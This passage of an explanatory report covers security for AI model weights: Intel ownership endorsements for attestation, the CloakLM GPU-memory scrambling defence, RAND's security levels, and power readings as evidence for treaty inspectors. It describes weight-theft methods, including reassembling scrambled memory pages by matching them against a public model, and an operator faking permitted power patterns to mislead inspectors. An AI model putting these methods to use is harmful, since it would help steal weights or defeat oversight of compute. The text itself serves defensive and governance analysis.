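Intel's version is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud provider. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), published in July, is a draft of the format. The customer compares the machine's identity number in the attestation report with the number in the statement. If they match, the customer learns the owner's name and can decide whether to trust that owner.

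The draft has no built-in way to cancel a statement early, so an outdated one can stay valid until it expires. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods, but Intel's tool defaults to five years. An owner can also reset the machine, which gives it a new identity number and makes the old statement useless, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual.

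According to the essay, Microsoft's attestation includes a signature showing that a machine runs in its cloud. When the essay was written, Google's attestation had no equivalent for virtual machines protected by Intel or AMD. Amazon's Nitro system also signs its reports, but it doesn't encrypt memory in the same way and doesn't protect against an Amazon employee with physical access.

An ownership statement makes it harder for an unknown hosting company to pass off its machine as part of a reputable cloud, but it doesn't protect a model from the cloud's own staff. The customer again has to trust the operator, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary. However, guards and access controls at a large data centre make the attack much harder to carry out.

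### CloakLM scrambles the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM is software that makes a stolen copy of a GPU's memory harder to use. Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker can copy raw data from the GPU's memory or from its connection to the main processor. The attacker might have physical access or control another machine in the data centre. They also assume that the operating system, drivers and serving software on the victim's machine are trustworthy, and that the attacker can't see where that software has placed each part of the model.

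Without CloakLM, an attacker can often work out where each layer's weights are in the GPU's memory, because common serving software stores them in long, unbroken stretches, in the same order as the layers. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their weights across the memory in 2 MB pages. It also fills the connection to the main processor with harmless traffic to slow down copying of the memory. The serving software records where everything is, so the model's output doesn't change.

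In the main test, the researchers gave the attacker the architecture and a prompt with its correct output. The attacker joined neighbouring pages into segments and tried them in different orders until the model produced that output. This rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but with CloakLM the attacker failed in the same time even on 64 MB. Those 64 MB are 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup> possible orders.

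An attacker doesn't have to guess the whole page order at random, because each page still contains readable weights. If a company only lightly adapted a public model, the attacker could compare every stolen page with every page of the public version. For 32 pages, this takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 comparisons. Jain and colleagues don't report testing this attack. They describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and expect attackers to adapt.

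The second test simulated, in software, an attacker who records data on its way to the GPU. The target was a small convolutional network (a type often used for images) that sorts inputs into two classes. Without CloakLM, the attacker recovered the network exactly. When CloakLM put the layers in random order, the accuracy of the attacker's copy fell from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. It is less clear how well this protects a large language model.

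CloakLM had no measurable effect on the time a model took to process prompts or produce tokens. Loading took 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and 35.5 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. Scattering the pages takes about 1.6 seconds on one GPU and nearly 3 seconds on two. A company can scatter them again while the model runs, and the researchers report a negligible slowdown from doing so every 1,000 or 1,500 steps. The slowdown depends on how fast the model is. If a step takes 30 milliseconds, a pause of 1.6 seconds every 1,000 steps would add about 5 percent to the running time.

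The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. This is still short compared with the weeks a service may keep a model loaded. CloakLM also doesn't address timing or power measurements, and Jain and colleagues don't try to hide the architecture. A cloud provider that controls the host's operating system could look up where the weights are.

### Side channels among other threats

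Guidance on protecting model weights treats side channels as one threat among many. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the US research organisation RAND, covers 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, according to Irregular's summary of the same title. The RAND report considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, and level 5 is meant to withstand the most capable of them. The list of attacks, which Nevo reproduces in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, includes side channels such as leaked emissions, as well as bribery, extortion, suppliers with access to information and armed break-ins.

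Similarly, the *Threat Model* of a later standard for level 5 lists side channels alongside insiders, suppliers, physical intrusion and network attacks. The standard's *Security Architecture* calls for equipment that conditions the power supply and buildings with shielding against radio emissions. These measures have to be part of the building's design, so a company can't easily add them after a leak.

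RAND's latest follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), covers the methods and design knowledge behind AI systems, including unpublished architectures. It identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes a separate set of five levels. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but design knowledge is also in code, documents and people's heads, and someone can pass on some of it in a short conversation. Shielding a data centre therefore does little to protect an architecture that employees discuss on an unprotected channel.

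This is a reason for most companies to secure accounts, files and staff access before paying for shielding. The order may be different for a camera manufacturer, because attackers can own its hardware without approaching the company.

### Power signals as evidence for inspectors

Suppressing power signals could also remove information that inspectors need. If governments agreed to limit the training of large models, power readings might help inspectors check that a data centre was only running existing ones. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that different workloads draw power in different patterns, but they tested one GPU rather than a whole data centre. A dishonest operator could also run extra work to imitate a permitted pattern. For both reasons, the readings would be supporting evidence rather than proof.

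Inspectors could ask for attestation reports instead, but the operator they are inspecting has the physical access that TEE.fail requires. A power meter that the inspectors control would give them a separate check. Decoy operations would make its readings harder to interpret, and conditioning the power supply could hide the pattern of power use from a meter outside the building. An operator could still block co-tenants' access to the sensors and give inspectors their own meter inside, but it would then have to trust them not to use the readings to learn about its models.
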